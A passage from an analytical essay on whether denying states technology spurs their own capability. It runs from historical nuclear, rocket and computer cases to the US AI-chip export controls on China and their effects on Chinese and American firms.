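That reply doesn't address the lesson other governments might draw from India's case. So far they have had little chance to act on it. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and the Nuclear Suppliers Group never granted it, though China has continued to sell Pakistan reactors. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2008 to follow India's example, but few wanted to leave before then either. A government thinking of copying India would have to accept decades of restricted trade and count on the great powers eventually wanting its friendship enough to change the rules, which very few countries are large enough to do.

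## Other technology denials, successful and failed

Suppliers also refused India fast computers and rocket technology. A June 2026 column in Deccan Herald summed up India's whole experience: "each denial eventually pushed India toward indigenous capability". People tell similar stories about Britain, France and China. Many of these stories are partly true, but they leave out the countries that gave up.

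The table compares ten cases using the same questions. In four of them, the country gave up or fell badly behind. A megaflop is a million arithmetic operations per second.

| Case | Ability before | What others refused | Effort afterwards | Result | Time taken | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, nuclear weapons | Scientists from the wartime bomb project | American atomic information, 1946 | Rose sharply | Atomic bomb 1952, hydrogen bomb 1957 | 6 and 11 years | 7 and 5 years behind the United States |
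| France, large computers | A computer industry short of money | The largest American machines, 1965 | Rose, mostly for medium-sized machines | Medium-sized machines | About 5 years | No rival to the largest American machines |
| Pakistan, weapon material | One small power reactor | A French reprocessing plant, 1978 | Was already rising | Weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s | About 7 years | Outdated centrifuges, but good enough for bombs |
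| India, supercomputers | Under 10 megaflops | An advanced Cray, late 1980s | Rose | 1,000 megaflops in 1991 | About 3 years | A sixteenth of the best Cray |
| India, cryogenic rocket engine | Simpler rocket engines | Russian know-how, 1993 | Rose | Successful flight in 2014 | About 20 years | Close to the Russian engine |
| China, supercomputers | The world's fastest, using Intel chips | More Intel chips, 2015 | Was already high | The world's fastest, using Chinese chips, 2016 | 14 months | Ahead on the main ranking, behind on memory-heavy work |
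| Taiwan, nuclear weapons | Trained physicists, later a Canadian reactor | Reprocessing, from the late 1960s | Continued in secret | No bomb | Ended in 1988 | No weapon |
| Argentina and partners, Condor II missile | A smaller rocket | Missile parts and skills, from 1987 | Fell | Cancelled | Ended in 1991 | No usable missile |
| Libya, centrifuges | A Soviet research reactor | Legal sales of enrichment plants | Rose and fell | No enriched uranium | Ended in 2003 | No working plant |
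| Soviet Union, computers | Good designs of its own | Advanced Western machines and parts, from about 1950 | Stayed high | A large but backward industry | Four decades | Widened from roughly 3 to 1 to 15 to 1 |

### Bombs and rocket engines

British physicists worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, and their government expected the partnership to continue. Congress ended it in 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to pass restricted atomic information to another country. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The UK Defence Journal quotes Sir Leonard Owen, a British nuclear engineer, as calling the act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves. The act certainly increased Britain's effort, but it probably didn't speed up the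 bomb, since the British had learned much of what they needed from the Americans before 1946 and could have used more help.

A month after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb, which was about four hundred times as powerful. The British cabinet decided in 1954 to build one too, and *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the first success to November 1957. The next year Congress relaxed the law to allow help with weapon design, but only for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain. A state that wanted American help with its bombs therefore had a reason to show that it could build them without that help.

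The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* says that the Americans then gave Britain detailed drawings of modern hydrogen bombs to make as its own, and gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. Access left Britain better armed but more dependent on the United States. The claim that denial backfires is about what a state can do alone, so Britain's experience gives it some support, even though denial probably delayed the first British bomb.

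Pakistan lost a French reprocessing plant and ended up enriching uranium instead, but France's refusal came too late to have caused the switch. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* summarizes a letter of March 1976 in which the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, told Washington that he saw no reason to delay signing the sale. France backed out only in 1978. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan had been home for more than two years and had brought back what he learned about centrifuges while working for a Dutch contractor to URENCO. Pakistan had begun its enrichment project even before he returned.

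France's withdrawal from the plant sale set back Pakistan's plutonium route. Pakistan had no large source of plutonium outside safeguards until its Khushab reactor started in 1998. But a bomb needs only one kind of weapon material, and Pakistan could still enrich uranium because European workshops kept selling it centrifuge parts. China also helped. As with Iran, stopping the sale of an inspected plant may have left outsiders knowing less about the country's nuclear program, in this case without greatly delaying its first bomb.

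India took much longer to develop a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. This type of engine gives more push per kilogram of fuel, so a rocket can carry heavier satellites. In 1991 the Russian agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India such engines and teach its engineers to make them. The United States objected that the know-how could help India build missiles, although fuel that must be kept extremely cold is poorly suited to a missile that has to be ready at short notice. After the United States sanctioned both sides of the deal, Russia withdrew the know-how in 1993 but still sold India seven finished rocket stages.

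India started its own cryogenic engine project in 1994. The engine's first flight failed in 2010, and its second succeeded in January 2014. The engine closely followed the Russian design, and the finished stages Russia supplied had allowed India to launch satellites in the meantime. A complete refusal might have made the project more urgent, but it would also have deprived the engineers of a working example.

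A first atomic bomb is a fixed target, because the physics doesn't change while a country is working on it. An upper-stage engine is largely one too. India built its engine half a century after the Americans first flew one, and it could still put satellites into the orbits India wanted. Denying a country a fixed target delays it, and the value of the delay depends on what happens in that time. The target can occasionally change, as it did for Britain when hydrogen bombs appeared, but Britain then had one new device to master and could complete that too.

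### Why computers are different

A country trying to match the fastest computers has to catch up with a leader that keeps improving. *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, published by France's atomic energy commission (CEA), says that the computing power available to the commission's weapon designers grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years, doubling roughly every thirteen months. At this rate, a country that finishes a machine three years after the leader finished an equivalent one has about a seventh of the leader's computing power. If it then improves as fast as the leader, it stays at a seventh. To catch up, it has to improve faster for years, usually with less money and experience.

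Soviet computers kept improving under Western export controls, but more slowly than American ones. From about 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through a committee called CoCom, withholding advanced computers and the tools to make them. Soviet engineers designed good machines anyway. Their BESM-6 of the late 1960s ran at about a million operations a second, perhaps a third of the speed of the best American computer. By the mid-1980s their Elbrus-2 ran at about 125 million, while the Cray-2 could reach nearly two billion. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but the gap had clearly grown.

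Western export controls weren't the only cause of the Soviet lag in computing, and possibly not the main one. Soviet planners rewarded factories for quantity rather than reliability, and separate ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. To make its machines compatible, Moscow decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360. The first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM had announced the original and two years after it had announced the successor. Copying gave Soviet users access to a great deal of Western software, but it more or less guaranteed that Soviet computing would stay behind.

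### France wanted computers for a bomb

American officials restricted computer sales to France to hinder its nuclear weapons program. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*, issued in April 1964, barred assistance that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort. This rule was hard to apply to computers because they also had other uses. Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant* that he could not yet decide whether blocking two pending computer sales would hold back the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

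Washington refused France an export license in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn 2013). Under a compromise in October 1966, the civil side of the CEA could buy American computers, while the weapons division remained under embargo. The civil side received a Control Data 6600, one of the fastest computers available, in October 1967. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, which the CEA's *60 ans DAM* (2018) lists among the weapons division's successes. The embargo may have delayed the bomb, but France could design a working device without matching the computing power of American laboratories.

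When the French weapons division wanted a larger Control Data computer in the mid-1970s, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued for the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He thought a refusal might slow the French "somewhat" but would not stop them, and they could try combining several less powerful American computers they already owned. He also hoped the sale would encourage France to accept tighter limits on exports of reprocessing plants, although Sauvagnargues had refused to delay the Pakistani contract two months earlier. Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had written in 1975, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, that one computer was probably too little to change France's position on nuclear exports.

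By then the United States was already secretly helping France with missiles and nuclear safety. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* reports that Kissinger saw "the basic orientation of French policy" as the real benefit to the United States in return. As with Britain, the United States eased its denial policy after its ally had acquired most of what the policy was meant to deny it.

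France's attempt to build its own computer industry was less successful than its nuclear weapons program. Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966, partly in response to the embargo and partly because America's General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. The state-backed CII concentrated on medium-sized business machines. Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan for a large computer, the P4, as very vague, and CII never built it.

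French customers could usually buy American computers anyway. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. The government therefore had to create much of the demand for French machines. *Plan Calcul* (2022) concludes that the state had wanted to establish a normal industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and client. In the mid-1970s the government gave up on an independent CII and merged it with the partly American Honeywell-Bull.

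France returned to supercomputers after ending nuclear tests in 1996, because it now needed simulations to check its weapons. The CEA designed a series of machines with a French manufacturer, which went on to sell supercomputers abroad. Steady government demand and a definite purpose probably helped more than the embargo had. France had regained the ability to design and assemble a supercomputer, but it still bought the Tera1000-2's most important part, the processor, from the American company Intel.

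### India's parallel machines and China's processors

In the late 1980s the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting but refused a more powerful one for research. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988. The existing Indian mainframes peaked at less than 10 megaflops, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, and the new center had three years and 375 million rupees to reach 1,000. It delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* estimates that the work took 300 person-years.

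C-DAC avoided the hardest part, building a very fast processor, by connecting many slower ones that worked on pieces of a problem at the same time. The processors were transputers, British chips designed for this kind of use. This was a real engineering achievement, but it depended on India still being able to buy the chips, because the denial covered a finished computer and not its components. Programs written for a Cray had to be divided up before they could run well on such a machine, so comparing peak speeds makes PARAM look better than it was.

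Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. After a later Cray sale to India fell through, Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's having to build its own computer "vindicates our policy". Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the same episode a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on the history of Cray machines, quotes both men. Milhollin judged the policy by the cost and delay it imposed on India, and Workman by the lost sale and, presumably, the lost influence. Neither measure shows what India would have built if it had been able to buy the Cray.

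By the mid-1990s C-DAC had sold thirty PARAM machines, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Nuclear, defense and aeronautical laboratories had also developed their own computers, so India spread scarce engineers over several similar projects. Then American suppliers returned to offer much better Crays. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected that they wanted to keep an Indian industry from developing. He had an interest in protecting his own machines, but a supplier can indeed hold back a local industry by refusing to sell a product while the customer has nothing like it, then selling a better one once a local version appears.

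In 1998 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, which Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) credits with 100 billion operations a second. The fastest American machine could do about eighteen times as many. The best Cray of 1991 had been about sixteen times as fast as the PARAM 8000, so India had roughly kept pace with the leaders but had not narrowed the gap. The PARAM 10000 still used imported processors, now from the American company Sun. C-DAC kept its purpose, and an official quoted in Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* said that American export controls had been "at the top of our mind" when it began.

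China was in a stronger position when the United States refused Intel a license in 2015 to export chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. American officials said that Chinese centers had used such machines for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast on the standard ranking and used processors designed in China. China must have started this work before the refusal, because it can't have designed the processor and built the machine from scratch in fourteen months. An earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011.

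The upgrade to Tianhe-2 is a better test of what the refusal changed, because the Intel chips were meant for it. The upgrade arrived about two years late, with Chinese accelerators. The refusal seems to have delayed it and given Chinese designers a customer that might otherwise have stayed with Intel. TaihuLight also had relatively slow memory. It was slower than the Tianhe-2 it had displaced on a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data, so the size of the performance gap depended on the task.

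### Taiwan, Condor II and Libya

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons program after China's first test in 1964. Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History* cites a declassified American intelligence estimate that directly links the test to the founding of the institute that ran the program. The United States discouraged sales of reprocessing technology from the late 1960s, but Canada supplied a research reactor that could produce plutonium. In September 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, who led the government, promised not to build reprocessing facilities, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). By April 1977 Taiwan had also closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material, according to American documents reported by Taipei Times (2007).

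Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, observes that even an ally as dependent as Taiwan tried hard to resist American pressure and left Washington unsure whether it had stopped its nuclear weapons work. Taiwan secretly resumed some of that work. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant, defected to the United States. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped building a plant that could have separated plutonium (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988) and shut down the Canadian reactor.

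Denying Taiwan equipment had slowed its program but had not made it give up. Washington could end the program because it had an informant, Chang, inside it and because Taiwan relied on American arms, trade and reactor fuel. Without Chang, Taiwan's 1976 pledge might have been a cover for a successful program. South Korea had given up its French plant because the United States had similar influence there.

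Argentina's Condor II was a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometers. Egypt joined the project, Iraq helped pay for it, and companies in West Germany and Italy supplied technology. In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to restrict their exports of missiles and missile parts. Egypt withdrew from the project after American agents uncovered a smuggling operation in 1988. Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991 and later gave up the remaining components.

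Argentina's military government had responded to the loss of American reactor fuel in 1978 by building an enrichment plant. By 1991, Carlos Menem's civilian government was short of money after hyperinflation and wanted good relations with Washington. Argentina's engineers were no less capable than before, but the country now had more to gain by stopping its missile program, which was harder to afford with few foreign partners left.

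Libya had money and a supplier willing to sell almost anything. It tried and failed to develop centrifuges with a German engineer in the 1980s, then turned to the Khan network, which delivered twenty complete machines and parts for 200 more starting in 1997. Libya later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model and received plans for a bomb. By late 2003 it had finished only one group of nine centrifuges and had enriched no uranium.

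Libya had already begun secret talks with Britain and the United States, partly to escape sanctions, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to it in October 2003. The seizure probably hurried Libya's decision to renounce its nuclear weapons program that December. But in two decades Libya had not acquired the engineers and workshops needed to use what it bought, so more deliveries might not have produced a working enrichment plant for many years.

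### The projects that leave no story

The way people describe PARAM shows the selection effect. The Better India, a website devoted to positive news, calls it "a major milestone in modern India's technological odyssey". India's Kaveri fighter engine was less successful. Foreign companies sold India jet engines but would not share how to make the hottest and most difficult parts. India started the Kaveri in the 1980s, but it never met its thrust target, and the fighter it was meant for still flies with American engines. Anyone who claims that each denial led to an Indian capability has to leave out the Kaveri or call it unfinished. Similarly, the Plan Calcul is well remembered in France, but it is mostly historians who discuss the large computer it was supposed to produce.

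Levite and Dalton report that some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons, or a threshold capability, between the 1950s and the 1980s. They name India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea as having succeeded, and Israel as presumed to have done so, which is about one in six. Many of the others had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with suppliers, so this proportion doesn't measure how often denial worked. It does suggest that a list consisting only of Pakistan and India would also be misleading, because most of the states that explored nuclear weapons did not get them.

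Six of the ten cases in the table led to a program that worked at least in part, but this share is not a reliable estimate of how often denial fails. The cases are known because a country celebrated a success, an archive opened, or a spy or inspector uncovered a secret, so they may not be representative.

### Who succeeded, and at what

An industrial base made a large difference. Britain had experienced scientists and China already had processor designers, while Libya could not assemble purchased parts into a plant. Pakistan had a weaker base than Britain or China but partly made up for it with Khan's knowledge and foreign components. Most of the successful programs could get something important from another supplier. India had British chips and Russian rocket stages, and France had American computers on the civil side of its atomic agency. These programs are therefore poor evidence of what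 a state can do when every supplier refuses.

Dependence on a protector helped to stop Taiwan, but it works only if the protector is willing to use it as leverage. Pakistan also received American aid, which Washington suspended in 1979 over the centrifuges. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed aid on a large scale. Pakistan continued enriching uranium. It still depended on the United States in some respects, but it had good reason to think Washington would not carry out its threats.

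A home market matters much more for computers than for bombs. A government can be the only customer for a bomb and pay whatever it costs, but a computer company needs enough sales to fund each new model. China's government could support several supercomputer projects at once, whereas CII and C-DAC had to compete with better American products whenever their customers were allowed to buy them. Any protection that denial gives a local manufacturer therefore ends if the supplier decides to sell again.

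The Soviet Union had scientists, industry, a large state market and no protector that could threaten it, yet it fell behind in computing while keeping up in nuclear weapons and rockets. Its economic system explains a good deal of this. So does the pace of improvement in computing, because a program that has one great success and then slows down is soon far behind. For the same reason, export controls on a fast-moving technology can preserve a lead for decades even if each control causes only a short delay.

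A supplier's lead in computing is useful to it only if the excluded country needs a computer close to the best available. French weapon designers did not, because the computing power required for a hydrogen bomb was fixed and became cheaper every year. A code breaker working against an opponent's newest cipher might need the fastest machine available. Officials deciding whether to refuse a computer therefore have to know what the buyer wants it for, which is difficult to establish for a general-purpose machine.

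## China's chip industry under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most capable AI accelerators, and the machines for making them, out of China. The Soviet Union faced similar controls on computers, but China has far more money, customers and foreign trade than the Soviet Union had.

No treaty forbids China to make any chip or train any model, and its 2014 semiconductor plan set the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030. Because China is trying to reach the frontier rather than stay below an agreed limit, it is not a hedger or a threshold state in the way that Japan or Iran might be. Its chip industry can still show whether denying a state technology makes it try harder to develop its own, and whether that effort produces more chips.

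### The controls and their reversals

The United States first restricted individual companies. In May 2019 it put Huawei, which designs China's leading accelerators, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American firms need a license to supply. In 2020 it extended the controls to foreign factories that used American technology to make Huawei's chips, so Huawei lost its manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. That December the United States added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the list.

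The October 2022 rules applied to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, says they restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage. Nvidia could no longer sell China its A100 and H100 chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions as the A800 and H800. A year later the bureau covered those chips too, by setting limits based on total processing performance and performance relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fewer cores but fast memory. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted more manufacturing tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that accelerators need.

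Since then Washington has reversed itself several times, and Beijing has begun to turn chips away.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20, for 15 percent of the proceeds | Raised security concerns and urged firms to avoid it |
| September 2025 | | Effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed the better H200, case by case | |
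| August 2026 | | Let in a limited number of H200s |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centers | Promised countermeasures |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips but much more capable than the H20. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed license applications for it with a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the new policy limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the country.

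Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In February, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August, China let in some chips for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

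In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were by then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

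Chinese internet companies evidently wanted the American chips, but their government mostly kept them out. Beijing may have worried about relying on American supply, since Washington had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, or it may simply have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Either way, it now reserves Chinese customers for Chinese suppliers, as the American controls had done unintentionally. Growth in Chinese chipmakers' sales since mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence of the effect of the American controls alone.

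### Where production gets stuck

Making an AI accelerator takes many steps, and a country that is good at most of them can still fail. Engineers design the chip with specialized software. A factory prints many copies of the design, layer by layer, onto a silicon wafer. Each copy is called a die, and some are faulty. A packaging plant joins the good dies to stacks of memory. Programmers then need software that lets thousands of chips work together on one model.

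Lithography, the printing step, uses the machine that is hardest to replace. The most advanced factories print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines with 193-nanometer light and prints the finest layers in several passes, which have to line up almost perfectly. It can make what the industry calls 7-nanometer chips this way. TSMC reached that class in 2018 and has since advanced three generations.

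Extra passes also mean more defects, which lower the yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model defects fall at random, and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its best accelerator had doubled in a year to nearly 40 percent. Its dies measure about 6.7 square centimeters, so a 40 percent yield implies roughly 0.14 defects per square centimeter. A phone chip of 1.1 square centimeters from the same production line would have a yield of about 86 percent. Huawei startled Washington in August 2023 with a phone that contained an advanced SMIC chip, but a factory can make such chips profitably and still waste most of its accelerators. (Real yields can be better than the formula suggests, because designers can switch off a faulty core and use the rest.)

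In 2025, memory probably limited China's production of AI accelerators more than chip printing did. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main accelerator that year, needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies outside China make nearly all of the world's supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei was using stacks bought before the December 2024 export ban, and that China's main producer, CXMT, might make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 accelerators.

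The processor dies are easier to obtain than the memory. A wafer holds about 80 dies, so a 40 percent yield leaves 32, enough for 16 accelerators with two dies each. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month would give 960,000 accelerators a year. SMIC reportedly aimed to process about 50,000 wafers a month at this technology level by the end of 2025, though phones and other products use many of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing has pressed Washington to relax the memory controls, which suggests that Chinese officials also see memory as a bottleneck. As of the service's September 2025 report, CXMT was not on the Entity List and could still buy some American equipment.

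Software is an easier obstacle to overcome. Most AI programmers use Nvidia's CUDA, which has had nearly twenty years of improvements, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes time. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Skilled engineers can solve such problems, and will solve them faster if they have no alternative.

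### How much China makes, and how good it is

Published estimates of Huawei's accelerator output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000. Bloomberg's reporting in September implied about 300,000 of the 910C model and a plan for 600,000 in 2026, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000 across all models. Kessler had reason to make the controls look effective. The estimates also cover different models and may differ in how they include Huawei's stock of foreign-made dies.

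After Huawei lost the right to order Ascend chips from TSMC, it used other design firms as intermediaries to have them made there. SemiAnalysis estimated that it obtained about 2.9 million dies this way. Much of what Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 may therefore have used dies made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea, and a count of Ascend accelerators overstates what China could make alone.

Since Huawei lost TSMC as a regular supplier, its chips have also fallen further behind Nvidia's. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

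| Period | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share of Nvidia's speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019–2020 | 256 (Ascend 910, made by TSMC) | 312 (A100) | 82% |
| 2025 | About 780 (Ascend 910C) | About 2,250 (B200) | 35% |

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, much as India did with its PARAM computers. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators and has about 1.7 times the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period. It also draws nearly four times the power, but this is less of a problem in China than elsewhere because electricity is plentiful. Using more chips, however, takes more of the dies and memory that are in short supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favors the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output for the year had about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 2 percent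 by 2027.

Chinese toolmakers supplied between 14 and 35 percent of the country's chip-making equipment in 2024 and 2025, depending on the source and what it included, but almost none of its lithography equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It also reported that month that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production, although the Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that such a machine can work.

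Chinese companies also use chips that Washington has tried to deny them. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that is right, smugglers may have delivered as much computing power that year as Huawei did. Chinese companies could also rent computing power. Earlier official guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), left this service outside the controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

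### What the controls did to firms

Several economists have tried to isolate the effect of export controls by comparing firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it didn't. The most careful study of Chinese research effort, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines an older American rule, from 2007, on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of physical goods, and officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped goods.

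After 2007, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell 89.5 percent from their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms' spending on research and development rose 49.1 percent, and their patent applications rose 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

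This is strong evidence that denying imports can increase research effort, but weaker evidence about capability, because a patent doesn't show that a firm can make a product cheaply, in quantity or to the standard of the import it lost. The comparison is also imperfect, since officials dropped goods partly because they had less military value or were available elsewhere, and firms buying those goods might have had less reason to do research anyway. Most of the 2007 goods were also much easier to replace than an EUV machine.

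Studies disagree about how the U.S. Entity List affected R&D and patenting by Chinese firms. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that being put on the list significantly raised R&D and patent applications among companies traded on mainland stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms on the list with similar firms not on it from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending or intensity. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that being put on the list reduced the number and quality of firms' patents, though less for firms that already held many patents or worked in fields where China was technologically close to the United States.

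That last detail may explain some of the disagreement. A large company with its own laboratories and access to capital can respond to being denied foreign technology by doing more research, while a smaller one loses its foreign partners and has little to replace them. A sample of large public companies would therefore show a more positive effect. The US government also tends to list firms that are already advancing in sensitive fields, and their research might have grown anyway. Two of the three datasets end in 2022, so they contain almost no evidence about the countrywide controls that began that October.

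In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) traced the suppliers and customers of Chinese firms on the American control lists. After losing American suppliers, the listed firms formed new links with Chinese ones, and foreign suppliers outside the controls earned more. There is also some evidence that the Chinese suppliers of listed firms expanded and became more profitable, while the listed firms tended to shrink without going out of business.

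The controls also hurt American suppliers. After a Chinese customer was listed, its suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent relative to expected returns. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the loss in market value at $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also declined, and they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. The suppliers had often stopped selling to unlisted Chinese customers as well, apparently because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on to listed companies.

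People who oppose the controls argue that such losses will eventually weaken American research. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that a complete break with the Chinese market would reduce sales by about $77 billion in the first year. So far the damage to research is hard to find. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no negative effect on innovation at thirty large chip companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The AI boom has given the companies other buyers. When the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the next year, Kress replied that total revenue would not be affected because there was unmet demand elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

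### Whether 2022 changed the trend

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 export controls. A 2014 plan came with a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan, and the Made in China 2025 program followed a year later. The government raised a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion, or roughly $47 billion, in 2024. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, which is consistent with a response to the controls. But three funds are too few to show a change in trend, and they leave out local subsidies and cheap loans. A Congressional Research Service report of August 2026, summarized by Legis1, puts state funding for Chinese chips above $150 billion.

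Some of the achievements that people credit to the countrywide controls of October 2022 also began before them. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and analysts found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. However, SMIC had already gone without EUV machines for several years, and the earlier refusal to supply them may have pushed it toward the method it used.

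American sales of chip-making tools to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly exports targeted by American rules with exports of other products and to other destinations, from 2017 to August 2024. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 percent. Exports of chip-making equipment from other jurisdictions rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan, and most of it came after the rules were tightened in late 2023.

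Chinese chipmakers were probably buying foreign tools while they still could. These purchases made them more dependent on foreign equipment in the short run, but gave them factories that will keep producing for years. The trade categories are too broad to separate tools for advanced chips from tools for ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much of the new equipment could help make accelerators. Bonnet and colleagues find that Chinese chip production expanded over the period, and think long-planned industrial policy probably contributed.

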